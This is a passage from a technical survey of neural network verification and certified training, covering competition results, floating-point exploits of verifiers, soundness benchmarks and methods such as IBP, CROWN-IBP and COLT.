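Since a verifier can represent weighted sums exactly, extra weights alone do not make its bounds looser. Relusplitter, a tool from George Mason University, shows how much unstable ReLUs matter by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more of them. An identity that holds for all x and t shows how this is possible:

x = t + ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x)

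If x lies in [1, 3], a ReLU returns it unchanged. With t = 2, the inputs of the two new ReLUs both range over [−1, 1], so both are unstable. The result is still x, but DeepPoly bounds the two ReLUs separately and can only prove that the result lies within 1 of x. On the Relusplitter benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 instances, while SuperSimple, which does not split problems into cases, settled 52.

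The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split the input set instead of the ReLUs. Cutting the range of each input into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two inputs and 100,000 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 10³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR image. This helps explain why five tools settled every instance on a group of networks that had up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs.

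The size of the perturbation can matter just as much. The VGG-16 instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, while PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Changing one pixel usually leaves most ReLUs stable, which makes the proof much easier than the size of the network suggests. The competition report does not give the radii, so the results can't be compared with robustness at the radius of 8/255 common for small classifiers. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether a network still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 instances on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

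A network with few parameters and inputs can still be hard to verify. On the drone controller, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything, while PyRAT and NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, found a few counterexamples but no proofs. The property covers whole rings of states instead of a small ball around one input, and the time limit averaged less than 30 seconds. Even networks trained to be verifiable can be difficult. On such networks, α,β-CROWN left 22 of 60 deliberately chosen instances unresolved.

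### A use in aviation

Aircraft manufacturers have to show certification authorities that a component has no unintended functions, and verification can supply part of the evidence. In April 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a technical report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Collins also contributed a benchmark of three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a part, such as a bearing or a pump, from a series of sensor readings. An airline could use these estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule.

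The benchmark has three kinds of property. Robustness properties cover changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 readings. Monotonicity properties check that the estimate moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. The rest require the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings lie within given ranges. Seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. Collins presents the networks as a realistic use case for future avionics, so the benchmark is preparation for certification and doesn't represent a certified product.

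### Rounding errors

A proof about a network usually treats numbers as exact, but computers round them. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when a computer works from left to right, because the numbers it can store near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, the result is 1. A network's output therefore depends slightly on the order in which a program adds numbers.

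*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used floating-point errors to defeat MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP).

1. They darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove the network robust there. Lowering the brightness factor by another ten-millionth makes the proof fail.
2. They use MIPVerify to find a point in the ball where the correct class has almost the smallest possible lead.
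3. They add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of this image until rounding errors tip the network into a different answer.

The final image lies inside the ball that MIPVerify had certified as free of adversarial examples. Jia and Rinard constructed such images for several standard CPU and GPU implementations of convolution, each with its own rounding errors.

An ordinary photograph would rarely lie so close to the limit, but an attacker can choose an input that does. An attacker who also supplies the network has an easier task, because the network can contain large numbers that cancel each other and magnify the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard built networks for which CROWN gives wrong results. This would matter to a company that accepts outside networks based on a verifier's verdict.

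DeepPoly guards against such errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval between them also covers the rounding error. This works when a network computes each layer as plain sums of products. Faster methods, such as Winograd convolution, rearrange the calculation and can produce larger errors, and Jia and Rinard leave open how well the approach would work for them. They also suggest using quantized networks, which avoid the problem because they calculate with whole numbers. Protection against rounding errors is still not standard among the fastest tools. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only on CPUs, and in 2026 they entered it on a machine with a GPU.

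### Wrong answers in the competition

In 2025 the organisers noticed that the same counterexample can violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the machines round differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once accepting only exact violations and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, more counterexamples count, and each one can cause another tool's proof to be scored as wrong.

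In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly, and they computed the output with a fixed software version. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still got its points, but the counterexample did not count against tools that reported a proof.

| Tool | Wrong answers 2025, exact | Wrong answers 2025, with tolerance | Wrong answers 2026 |
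|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, and only false proofs make a verifier unsound. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. But SobolBox can report a property as proved when sampling and optimisation find no violation, and its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. So "verified" in the results does not mean the same thing for every tool.

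The counts also miss errors, because the organisers usually notice a false proof only when some tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 the Marabou team reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark that later turned out to be unsound. In 2026 ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances of the same benchmark, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result may be correct, but the competition was unlikely to expose an error because the benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all instances with known counterexamples.

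### Planting errors for verifiers to miss

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this gap by training networks to have counterexamples that only the designers know about. They picked a random point in the ball around a training input and trained the network to give a wrong answer there. They also used adversarial training to make the network robust at other points, so that attacks don't find the planted counterexample.

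These two aims conflict because attacks easily find a planted point where the wrong class wins by a large margin, so the training stops rewarding the margin once it reaches a set size. Each round of adversarial training can also undo earlier ones, so the group trains on attacks from several recent rounds at once. They then discard every planted counterexample that a stronger attack can find. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

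The benchmark revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Some of the group also develop α,β-CROWN, so they found errors in their own tool. The group entered a smaller version with 60 instances in the 2026 competition. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers, α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck gave none and settled 53 instances. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes logic puzzles with known solutions as networks, so the correct verdict is also known in advance. Four tools got all 100 of its instances right.

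### Checking the proof and the verifier

Tests like these can find bugs but cannot show that none remain. Checking every proof separately would be more reliable. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but outsiders cannot check a verdict of "proved" that comes without a proof. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Some verifiers already produce them, but Zhou and colleagues point out that each method works only with a particular verifier.

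In principle, a branch-and-bound verifier could produce a proof for a separate program to check. The proof would list all the cases, together with the slopes and multipliers that gave each case a positive lower bound. The bounds are sound for any permitted slopes and multipliers, so the check would not depend on how the verifier found them. The checker would only have to confirm that the cases cover the whole input set and recompute the bounds, using exact fractions to avoid rounding. For a problem with many thousands of cases, this could still take a long time.

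Another option is to prove that the verifier's rules are sound. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Gagandeep Singh, one of DeepPoly's developers, introduced a small programming language for this purpose. A user states what the bounds of each unit must satisfy, for instance that the lower bound never exceeds the unit's value, and writes a transfer function for each operation. ConstraintFlow then uses Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to check whether bounds that are correct before the operation can become incorrect after it.

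DeepPoly takes 13 lines in ConstraintFlow, compared with thousands of lines of C in the original, though the ConstraintFlow version is slightly simpler because it always gives an unstable ReLU a lower line of slope 0. Z3 proved this version's ReLU rule in about a second. The proof for weighted sums of up to 2,048 units, which involve back-substitution, took about half an hour, although the paper's abstract gives the time as a few minutes. The group also inserted random bugs, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and ConstraintFlow detected all of them.

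The first version of ConstraintFlow limits the width of a layer and does not support sigmoid or tanh. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a successor, ProveSound, that covers networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters per layer. Both check the rules as written in the ConstraintFlow language, so they could still miss a bug in the separate GPU code that a competition tool runs.

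### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Even a flawless proof of robustness may not protect a system from attackers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates, which prove that a network's answer is stable around a particular input, may currently offer more "security theater" than security. They first note that a stable answer can be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct answers, but a system in use has no correct labels to compare with.

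An image that an attacker has already altered can therefore get a certificate too, and the certificate does not reveal the attack. Verification can still rule out a successful attack if the attacker's limit is known. Suppose an attacker turns x into x′ without changing any pixel by more than ε, and a verifier certifies x′ at radius ε. Then x lies inside the certified ball around x′, so the network gives both images the same answer. An adversarial example changes the answer, so it can only be certified at a radius smaller than the attacker's change. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate guarantees a constant answer against an attacker with a known limit, but they stress that the answer may still be wrong.

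Real attackers do not have to stay within the limit a certificate covers. They can rotate an image or make changes that are small by a different measure. For example, a certificate might have a radius of 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by t gives a distance of about 55t, so the certificate covers such a change only if t is at most about 0.009, or 2.3/255. Researchers can verify additional input sets, as ERAN does for rotations, but each set needs its own proof, and a single gap can be enough for an attacker. These certificates do not cover attacks during training, such as hidden backdoors.

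Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend sharing certificates only with trusted users. This concern applies mainly to systems that issue a certificate with every answer. The SRI Lab's experiments verify a fixed test set and report one overall percentage, which gives an attacker far less information.

Finally, Cullen and colleagues argue that organisations that hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other safeguards. They consider two objections, that partial protection is better than none and that today's users are specialists who understand the limits. They answer that managers without technical training may not understand those limits. This is plausible, but they support it mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting personal data, and not with evidence on how organisations use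 certified networks.

Much of this argument does not apply to proofs about controllers, where there may be no attacker. The input set then comes from the physics of the system, such as all the positions and speeds a drone can have, so nobody has to guess an attacker's limits. But the drone benchmark models the drone's motion with a small neural network, so the proof of stability applies to the real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

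## How can a network be trained so that it is easy to verify?

How much a verifier can prove depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) compares two three-layer convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 at the same radius. A handwritten verifier proved 96% of the robustness properties on the network trained with DiffAI, the SRI Lab's first certified training method, and 1% on the network trained with adversarial training.

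Ordinary training uses only the network's outputs on single inputs, so nothing stops the bounds from growing. Interval arithmetic adds up the widths of all the intervals that enter a weighted sum. If the absolute values of the weights in each sum add up to 2, an interval can double in width at every layer and become about a thousand times wider after ten layers. Wide intervals are also more likely to contain zero, which makes more ReLUs unstable and loosens zonotope and DeepPoly bounds too. Adversarial training has the same problem, because the altered images it uses are still single inputs.

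Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for unstable ReLUs to the training objective, so that a MILP solver has fewer cases to check afterwards. Certified training goes further and optimizes the verifier's bound itself.

### The objective, from below and from above

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its scores are. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. If mⱼ is the margin by which the correct class beats class j, this loss is

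L = log(1 + Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ)),

with the natural logarithm and a sum over all wrong classes. It is close to zero when every margin is large.

For robustness, Madry and colleagues proposed to minimize the worst loss in the ball around each training example instead of the loss at the example itself. With θ for the weights and an average over examples x with labels y, the objective is

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in the ε-ball around x of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

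The inner maximum is as hard to compute as an exact robustness check, so every practical method replaces it with something easier.

Adversarial training estimates the maximum loss in the ball from below. An attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it, and the network trains on the point the attack reaches. The true maximum may be higher. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 for which PGD finds no misclassified image within radius 0.1, even with 200 steps and ten restarts. An exhaustive search of the same ball finds an image that the network classifies as a 2.

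Certified training bounds the maximum from above. A verifier computes a lower bound for each margin, and these bounds take the place of the margins in the loss. Because the loss falls whenever a margin rises, the result is never below the true worst case:

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

If the certified loss of an example is below log 2 (about 0.69), the sum in the formula is less than 1, so every margin is positive. The network is then provably robust at that example.

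### DiffAI: using the bound as a loss

In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter had already trained small networks against a provable bound based on linear programming. Computing the bound took about as much work as running the network once for every input dimension, plus more work for unstable ReLUs. Wong and Kolter call this completely infeasible for ImageNet, a collection of large photographs.

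*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) introduced DiffAI, which trains networks using the abstract domains the SRI Lab already used for verification. The transfer functions of these domains consist of additions, multiplications, absolute values and comparisons, which a machine learning library can differentiate just as it differentiates the network itself. The gradient shows how a small change to each weight would affect the final bound, so training can use it to improve that bound.

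The simplest version uses boxes. A more precise version uses hybrid zonotopes, which describe each unit by

xᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼεⱼ + rᵢηᵢ.

Units share the noise symbols εⱼ, as in an ordinary zonotope, while ηᵢ affects only unit i. All of the symbols range over [−1, 1], so without the shared ones the set is a box. A layer with weights W and biases b turns c into Wc + b, A into WA and r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

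The private error term rᵢ keeps the computation small. DeepZ adds a noise symbol for every unstable ReLU, whereas a hybrid zonotope can put the new error into rᵢ, so the number of shared symbols stays the same from layer to layer. For an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u], the output can become the interval [0, u], which discards its dependence on other units. It can also become x plus an error between 0 and −l, which keeps the dependence but allows negative outputs.

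DiffAI certified 96.6% of MNIST images at radius 0.1, with a standard accuracy of 99.0%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, it certified 52.2%, with a standard accuracy of 62.0%. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (Mirman, Singh and Vechev, 2019) extended DiffAI to much deeper networks, including ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100. It added layers that adjust the precision of the abstraction partway through the network, and a small language for combining losses on shapes with losses on single inputs.

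### IBP training: cheap bounds and a slow start

Gowal and colleagues, at DeepMind, showed that boxes could achieve far more than these first results suggested. Their method is known simply as IBP, after the interval bound propagation it uses. It stores each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. For a layer Wx + b,

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r.

To apply the ReLU, the method converts the centre and radius back to lower and upper bounds. In the example network, the inputs have centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1), so s and d have centre (0, 0) and radius (2, 2), which gives the interval [−2, 2] for each.

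The final intervals bound each class's logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability. The paper's "worst-case logits" combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bound for every other class. The logits may be unable to take all these values at once, because they depend on the same inputs. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the comparison between two classes into the last layer of weights before they compute the interval.

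Suppose the example network's outputs y and q are the scores of two classes, and y is the score of the correct class. Bounding y and q separately only proves that the margin y − q is at least −1, which gives a certified loss of 1.31. Subtracting q from y before computing the bounds gives the true minimum margin of 1, which lowers the certified loss to 0.31.

Training on the certified loss alone often fails because an untrained network has very loose bounds. A network with all weights at zero gives every class the same score and has intervals of zero width, so for ten classes its certified loss is log 10, or about 2.3, at any radius. If the current bounds give a higher loss than that, training can lower the loss by making the network ignore its input, which leaves it useless as a classifier.

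Gowal and colleagues avoid this with a mixed loss and a gradual schedule. The loss is

κ · (loss on the original image) + (1 − κ) · (loss on the worst-case logits).

The weight κ starts at 1 so that the network first learns to classify ordinary images. κ then falls slowly to 0.5, while ε rises from zero to its final value, which can exceed the radius used for testing. For MNIST tested at radius 0.3, they trained at 0.4. In their experiments, the gradual increase of ε was necessary.

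On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with a later version of Wong and Kolter's method. IBP's speed allowed the group to train larger networks and try many more settings. On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP raised the best certified accuracy from 80.7% to 92.0%, with a standard accuracy of 98.3%.

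Training had also made the networks easier to verify with interval bounds. On that MNIST network, intervals alone certified 91.8% of the images, compared with 92.0% for the MILP-based check. On CIFAR-10, the two figures were 31.6% and 32.0% at 8/255, but 44.1% and 50.0% at 2/255. Intervals are usually a poor way to verify a network, but when the network has been trained for them, a better verifier may certify few additional images.

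### CROWN-IBP: a tighter bound at the output

A network that is easy to verify with intervals is not necessarily easy to verify with other methods. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP for radius 0.3. Intervals certified 89.3% of the test images, but CROWN certified only 34.7%. CROWN's lower line for a ReLU can fall below zero, while an interval's lower bound cannot. On this network, tracking dependencies did not tighten CROWN's bounds enough to make up for this.

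Their own method, CROWN-IBP, combines interval bounds with CROWN. A forward interval pass bounds all the hidden units, then a backward CROWN pass bounds only the margins between classes. With ten classes, this backward pass takes about ten times as long as running the network. Full CROWN would repeat the backward pass for every hidden unit, which would take on the order of 5,000 times as long as running the network if it had five layers of 1,000 units.

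The loss uses a weighted average of the two lower bounds on each margin:

(1 − β) · (interval bound) + β · (CROWN-IBP bound)

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. In most experiments, β, the weight on the CROWN bound, fell from 1 to 0 during training, so CROWN guided the early phase, when interval bounds are loosest, and interval bounds guided the later phase. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, β stayed at 1 throughout. Gowal and Stanforth, who helped develop IBP, also worked on CROWN-IBP. Under equal settings, CROWN-IBP gave better standard and certified accuracy than IBP alone.

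### COLT: attacking the relaxation

The SRI Lab's next method, convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), combined attacks with relaxations. Balunovic and Vechev (2020) introduced it in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*. A relaxation can contain points that no input produces. These points can make a proof fail, but an ordinary attack never finds them, so COLT runs its attacks inside the relaxation.

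In the example network, p = ReLU(a + b) never exceeds 2. To prove p < 2.5, a verifier might enclose the outputs a and b of the first ReLU layer in the DeepZ zonotope. This zonotope contains the point a = b = 1.5, which would make p = 3. An attack that searches the zonotope can find this point, although an attack on x1 and x2 cannot. Training can then adjust the later weights so that p < 2.5 at this point too.

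COLT trains in stages.

1. It trains the whole network with ordinary adversarial training, attacking the ε-ball around each image.
2. It freezes the first layer, so its weights no longer change, and encloses everything that layer can output for the ball in a zonotope.
3. It searches the zonotope for the point where the remaining layers have the highest loss, and updates those layers to reduce the loss there.
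4. It freezes the next layer, encloses the outputs of all the frozen layers in a new zonotope and repeats the attack from there, moving deeper with each stage.

The PGD attack in step 3 has to return to the zonotope after every step, which could be difficult to do directly because a zonotope can have an enormous number of sides. But every point in a zonotope has the form a + Ae, where a is the centre, A is a matrix and each entry of e lies in [−1, 1]. The attack can therefore change e instead of the point itself and clip any entry that leaves this range to −1 or 1.

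Before freezing each layer, COLT also trains it with a penalty in the loss. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes this penalty as −lu for every unstable ReLU in the next layer, where l and u are the bounds on the ReLU's input. This equals the area of the DeepZ strip, so the penalty favours stable units and tight relaxations.

The attack places COLT between the two kinds of training. The attack may find a point in the zonotope with a higher loss than any real input has, so the training loss can exceed the true worst case. It can also miss the worst point in the zonotope, so the loss is not a guaranteed upper bound. This does not affect soundness, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

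The table compares the main methods on CIFAR-10. The figures come from different networks and verifiers, so small differences mean little.

| Training method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 84.5% | – | 87.3% | – |
| Wong and colleagues | 68.3% | 53.9% | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| DiffAI | 62.0% | 52.2% | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| IBP | 70.2% | 50.0% | 49.5% | 32.0% |
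| CROWN-IBP | 71.5% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |

Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal's group that IBP's result at 8/255 required an additional adversarial loss, and that certified accuracy without it was 27.1%.

At 2/255, *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* reports certified accuracy about 6.5 percentage points higher and standard accuracy about 7 points higher than the best competing result, which matches CROWN-IBP's. A better verifier cannot explain all of the improvement, because COLT also produced a more robust network. CROWN-IBP's network withstood a PGD attack on only 59.7% of the images, so even a perfect verifier could not have certified it on the 60.5% that COLT reached.

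At a radius of 8/255, COLT lost this advantage. With a different weighting of the two losses, CROWN-IBP reached 54.5% standard and 30.5% certified accuracy, both higher than COLT's. A larger radius makes more ReLUs unstable and the zonotopes larger. By the time COLT attacks a deep layer, the earlier layers that determine the zonotope's size can no longer change.

### Why COLT stayed small

A zonotope needs one noise symbol for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, plus more for unstable ReLUs. For a layer of 16,384 units, the matrix A has at least 50 million entries per image. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these take about 200 megabytes, or 20 gigabytes for a batch of 100 images. To avoid storing the whole matrix, COLT estimates l and u from random projections during training. It still has to propagate the region through the frozen layers and run a multi-step attack at every stage.

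It also takes a lot of tuning, because each stage has its own training radius and weight for the ReLU penalty. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) criticizes the number of regularization weights that must be chosen by hand, and points out that the penalties don't guarantee tighter bounds. The paper also tried layerwise attacks within its own interval-based method and found that most of the improvement came from the first two layers, so a long series of stages may not help a deep network much.

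Networks trained with COLT need a precise verifier, and certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days, according to the instructions Balunovic and Vechev published with their code. Networks trained with IBP need little more than an interval pass.

### The price in standard accuracy

Networks trained with any of these methods classify fewer ordinary images correctly than adversarially trained networks do. At a radius of 8/255, the difference in the table is at least 35 percentage points. Gowal and colleagues found the same problem in their largest experiment, which used ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and a radius of only 1/255. Their IBP network had 1.8 million hidden units and chose among 1,000 classes. It reached 16.0% standard accuracy and 6.1% certified accuracy, while the same type of network reached 51.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 48.5%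 with adversarial training.

The radius formula suggests one reason. When a unit's new radius is |W|r, a small increase in the size of a weight widens the interval in proportion to the radius of the input it multiplies. A loss that penalizes wide intervals therefore pushes weights towards zero, especially those attached to uncertain inputs. Researchers call this pressure regularization. Some of it may be harmless, since the same function can have forms that are easier or harder to verify. But a network also needs large weights of opposite sign to pick out fine differences between images, and these weights widen the intervals even where their effects would cancel.

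In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues explain that training with an imprecise verifier regularizes the network too strongly and reduces standard accuracy, while a precise verifier can make the optimization too complicated to solve well. They also describe ProFIt, a method that finds which parts of an image a robustness proof relies on. Proofs for ordinarily trained networks relied on features that make no sense to people. Proofs for networks with certified training did not, but they also missed some meaningful features, which fits the idea that this training removes useful information along with fragile information.

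The loss weights let a developer choose how much standard accuracy to trade for certified accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP experiments at 8/255, keeping the weight κ at zero throughout training gave the best certified accuracy, 33.1%. Compared with that run, lowering κ from 1 to 0.5 during training raised standard accuracy by 8.5 percentage points and reduced certified accuracy by 2.6.

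A single pair of figures can thus make a method look better or worse than it is. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method automatically and compared the methods across the whole range of trade-offs they could reach. They often found settings that beat the published results on both measures, so part of the accuracy loss that earlier papers attributed to certified training was due to poor tuning.

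## Why do looser bounds often train better networks?

Training with intervals, the loosest relaxation in common use, has often given higher certified accuracy than training with zonotopes or DeepPoly. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, because tighter bounds let a verifier prove more about a finished network, and one would expect them to help during training too.

### The paradox

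In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional MNIST network with each of five relaxations, then certified each result at radius 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. To measure each relaxation's tightness, they plotted the share of images it could certify on an ordinarily trained network against the radius, and computed the area under the curve. In the table, hBox is a hybrid zonotope that replaces every unstable ReLU with the interval [0, u], and CROWN-IBP uses its CROWN bound throughout training.

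| Relaxation | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly / CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

They repeated the comparison on six combinations of dataset and network. A tighter relaxation beat intervals only once, when CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% against 40.4% for intervals on a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images.

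On any network, hBox certifies every image that intervals certify, so the best network for intervals would score at least as well with hBox. A perfect optimizer would therefore do at least as well training with hBox as with intervals. Training with hBox actually did worse, so gradient descent must have missed better weights.

The paradox also depends on the radius. *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues) compares intervals with CROWN-IBP, Wong and Kolter's method (whose bounds match DeepZ's), and its own method. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, converted from the paper's error rates.

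| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 44.6% | 37.2% | 31.2% | 29.1% | 21.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.9% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 24.6% | 15.6% |
| Wong and Kolter | 51.5% | 38.1% | 31.0% | 27.0% | 17.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | 50.6% | 38.5% | 33.1% | 30.3% | 22.1% |

Interval training came last at 2/255 but beat both older methods from 6/255 upwards. Part of its deficit at 2/255 may come from the verifier, since Lee's group also checked each network with the bound used to train it. A stronger verifier had certified clearly more images than intervals did on Gowal's interval-trained network at this radius.

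### Jumps and bends in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues traced the failure of gradient descent to two properties of the loss. The first is continuity, meaning that a tiny change in the weights should not make the bound jump.

A network with a single weight w shows how DeepPoly breaks this rule. Let y = ReLU(x + w) + 1 for inputs x between −1 and 1, so the ReLU's input ranges over [w − 1, w + 1]. For w between −1 and 0, DeepPoly uses a lower line of slope 0, and its lower bound on y is 1. For w between 0 and 1, it uses slope 1, and the bound is w. As w rises past 0, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum stays at 1 and interval bounds give it exactly. The bound's gradient does not reflect this drop, because it is 0 just below w = 0 and 1 just above.

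The hBox relaxation jumps at a different point, where a ReLU becomes stable and the exact value replaces the interval [0, u]. Suppose a network subtracts one copy of ReLU(x + w) from another, which always gives 0. The lower bound from hBox falls towards −2 as w approaches 1, then jumps to 0 at w = 1. Intervals and DeepZ have no such jumps. DeepZ's slope u/(u − l) smoothly approaches 0 or 1 as a ReLU becomes stable.

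The second property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by δ along the gradient, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. With DeepZ and DeepPoly, δ appears in both the numerator and denominator of u/(u − l), and each later layer combines many such fractions. The bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach 60,000 for three weight layers of 100 units. This degree is a worst case, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

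The strongest evidence that jumps do harm comes from an experiment in which the group deliberately loosened interval bounds. One version widened every interval by 1 at both ends before each ReLU. Other versions widened it by an amount that followed a sawtooth pattern and never exceeded 1, so their bounds were tighter but had jumps. The version with constant widening reached a certified accuracy of 80.0% on MNIST. The sawtooth version with the fewest jumps reached 81.8%, and the one with the most reached only 57.0%. The benefit of tighter bounds therefore outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not from many.

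Discontinuity and sensitivity do not explain the whole ranking. CROWN-IBP has both properties, yet it beat DeepZ, which is only sensitive, in all six comparisons. The group also tried to repair the relaxations, for example by holding DeepPoly's lower slope at 1. This removed the jump at u = −l but created another at u = 0, and none of the repaired versions outperformed intervals.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring the loss during training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the tighter methods began with lower losses than interval bounds but ended with higher ones. As ε grew, the tighter methods' losses varied more along each gradient step, and their successive gradients pointed in less consistent directions. Lee and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the gradient can change from one step to the next. This limit depends on how quickly the linear bounds' slopes with respect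 to the input change with the weights. Interval bounds are constant in the input, so their slopes are always zero and the terms for slope changes vanish.

Jovanović's group objects that the proof assumes a smoothness that hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP lack, so it cannot explain the results for those three methods. The measurements do not depend on the proof, however, and the training method built on them beat intervals at every radius in the table above. The method adjusts the lower slopes with one gradient step, which tightens the bound and also sets many slopes to zero.

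### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the obstacle, smoothing it should let tighter relaxations win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues tested this prediction in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They replaced the loss L(θ) at weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + δ), with each entry of δ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

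In the one-weight example, smoothing turns the sudden drop at w = 0 into a continuous slope. The paper proves that the smoothed loss has derivatives of every order, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast. The effect depends on σ. On a three-layer network, σ = 10⁻⁶ left an unwanted local minimum in DeepPoly's loss, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss almost completely.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so the group used two approximations. The first, PGPE, needs no gradients of the bound. It draws random changes δ to the weights θ, compares the losses at θ + δ and θ − δ, and moves the weights towards the lower loss. The table shows certified accuracy for three-layer networks, all checked with the same strong verifier, MN-BaB.

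| Dataset and radius | Intervals, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | Intervals, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

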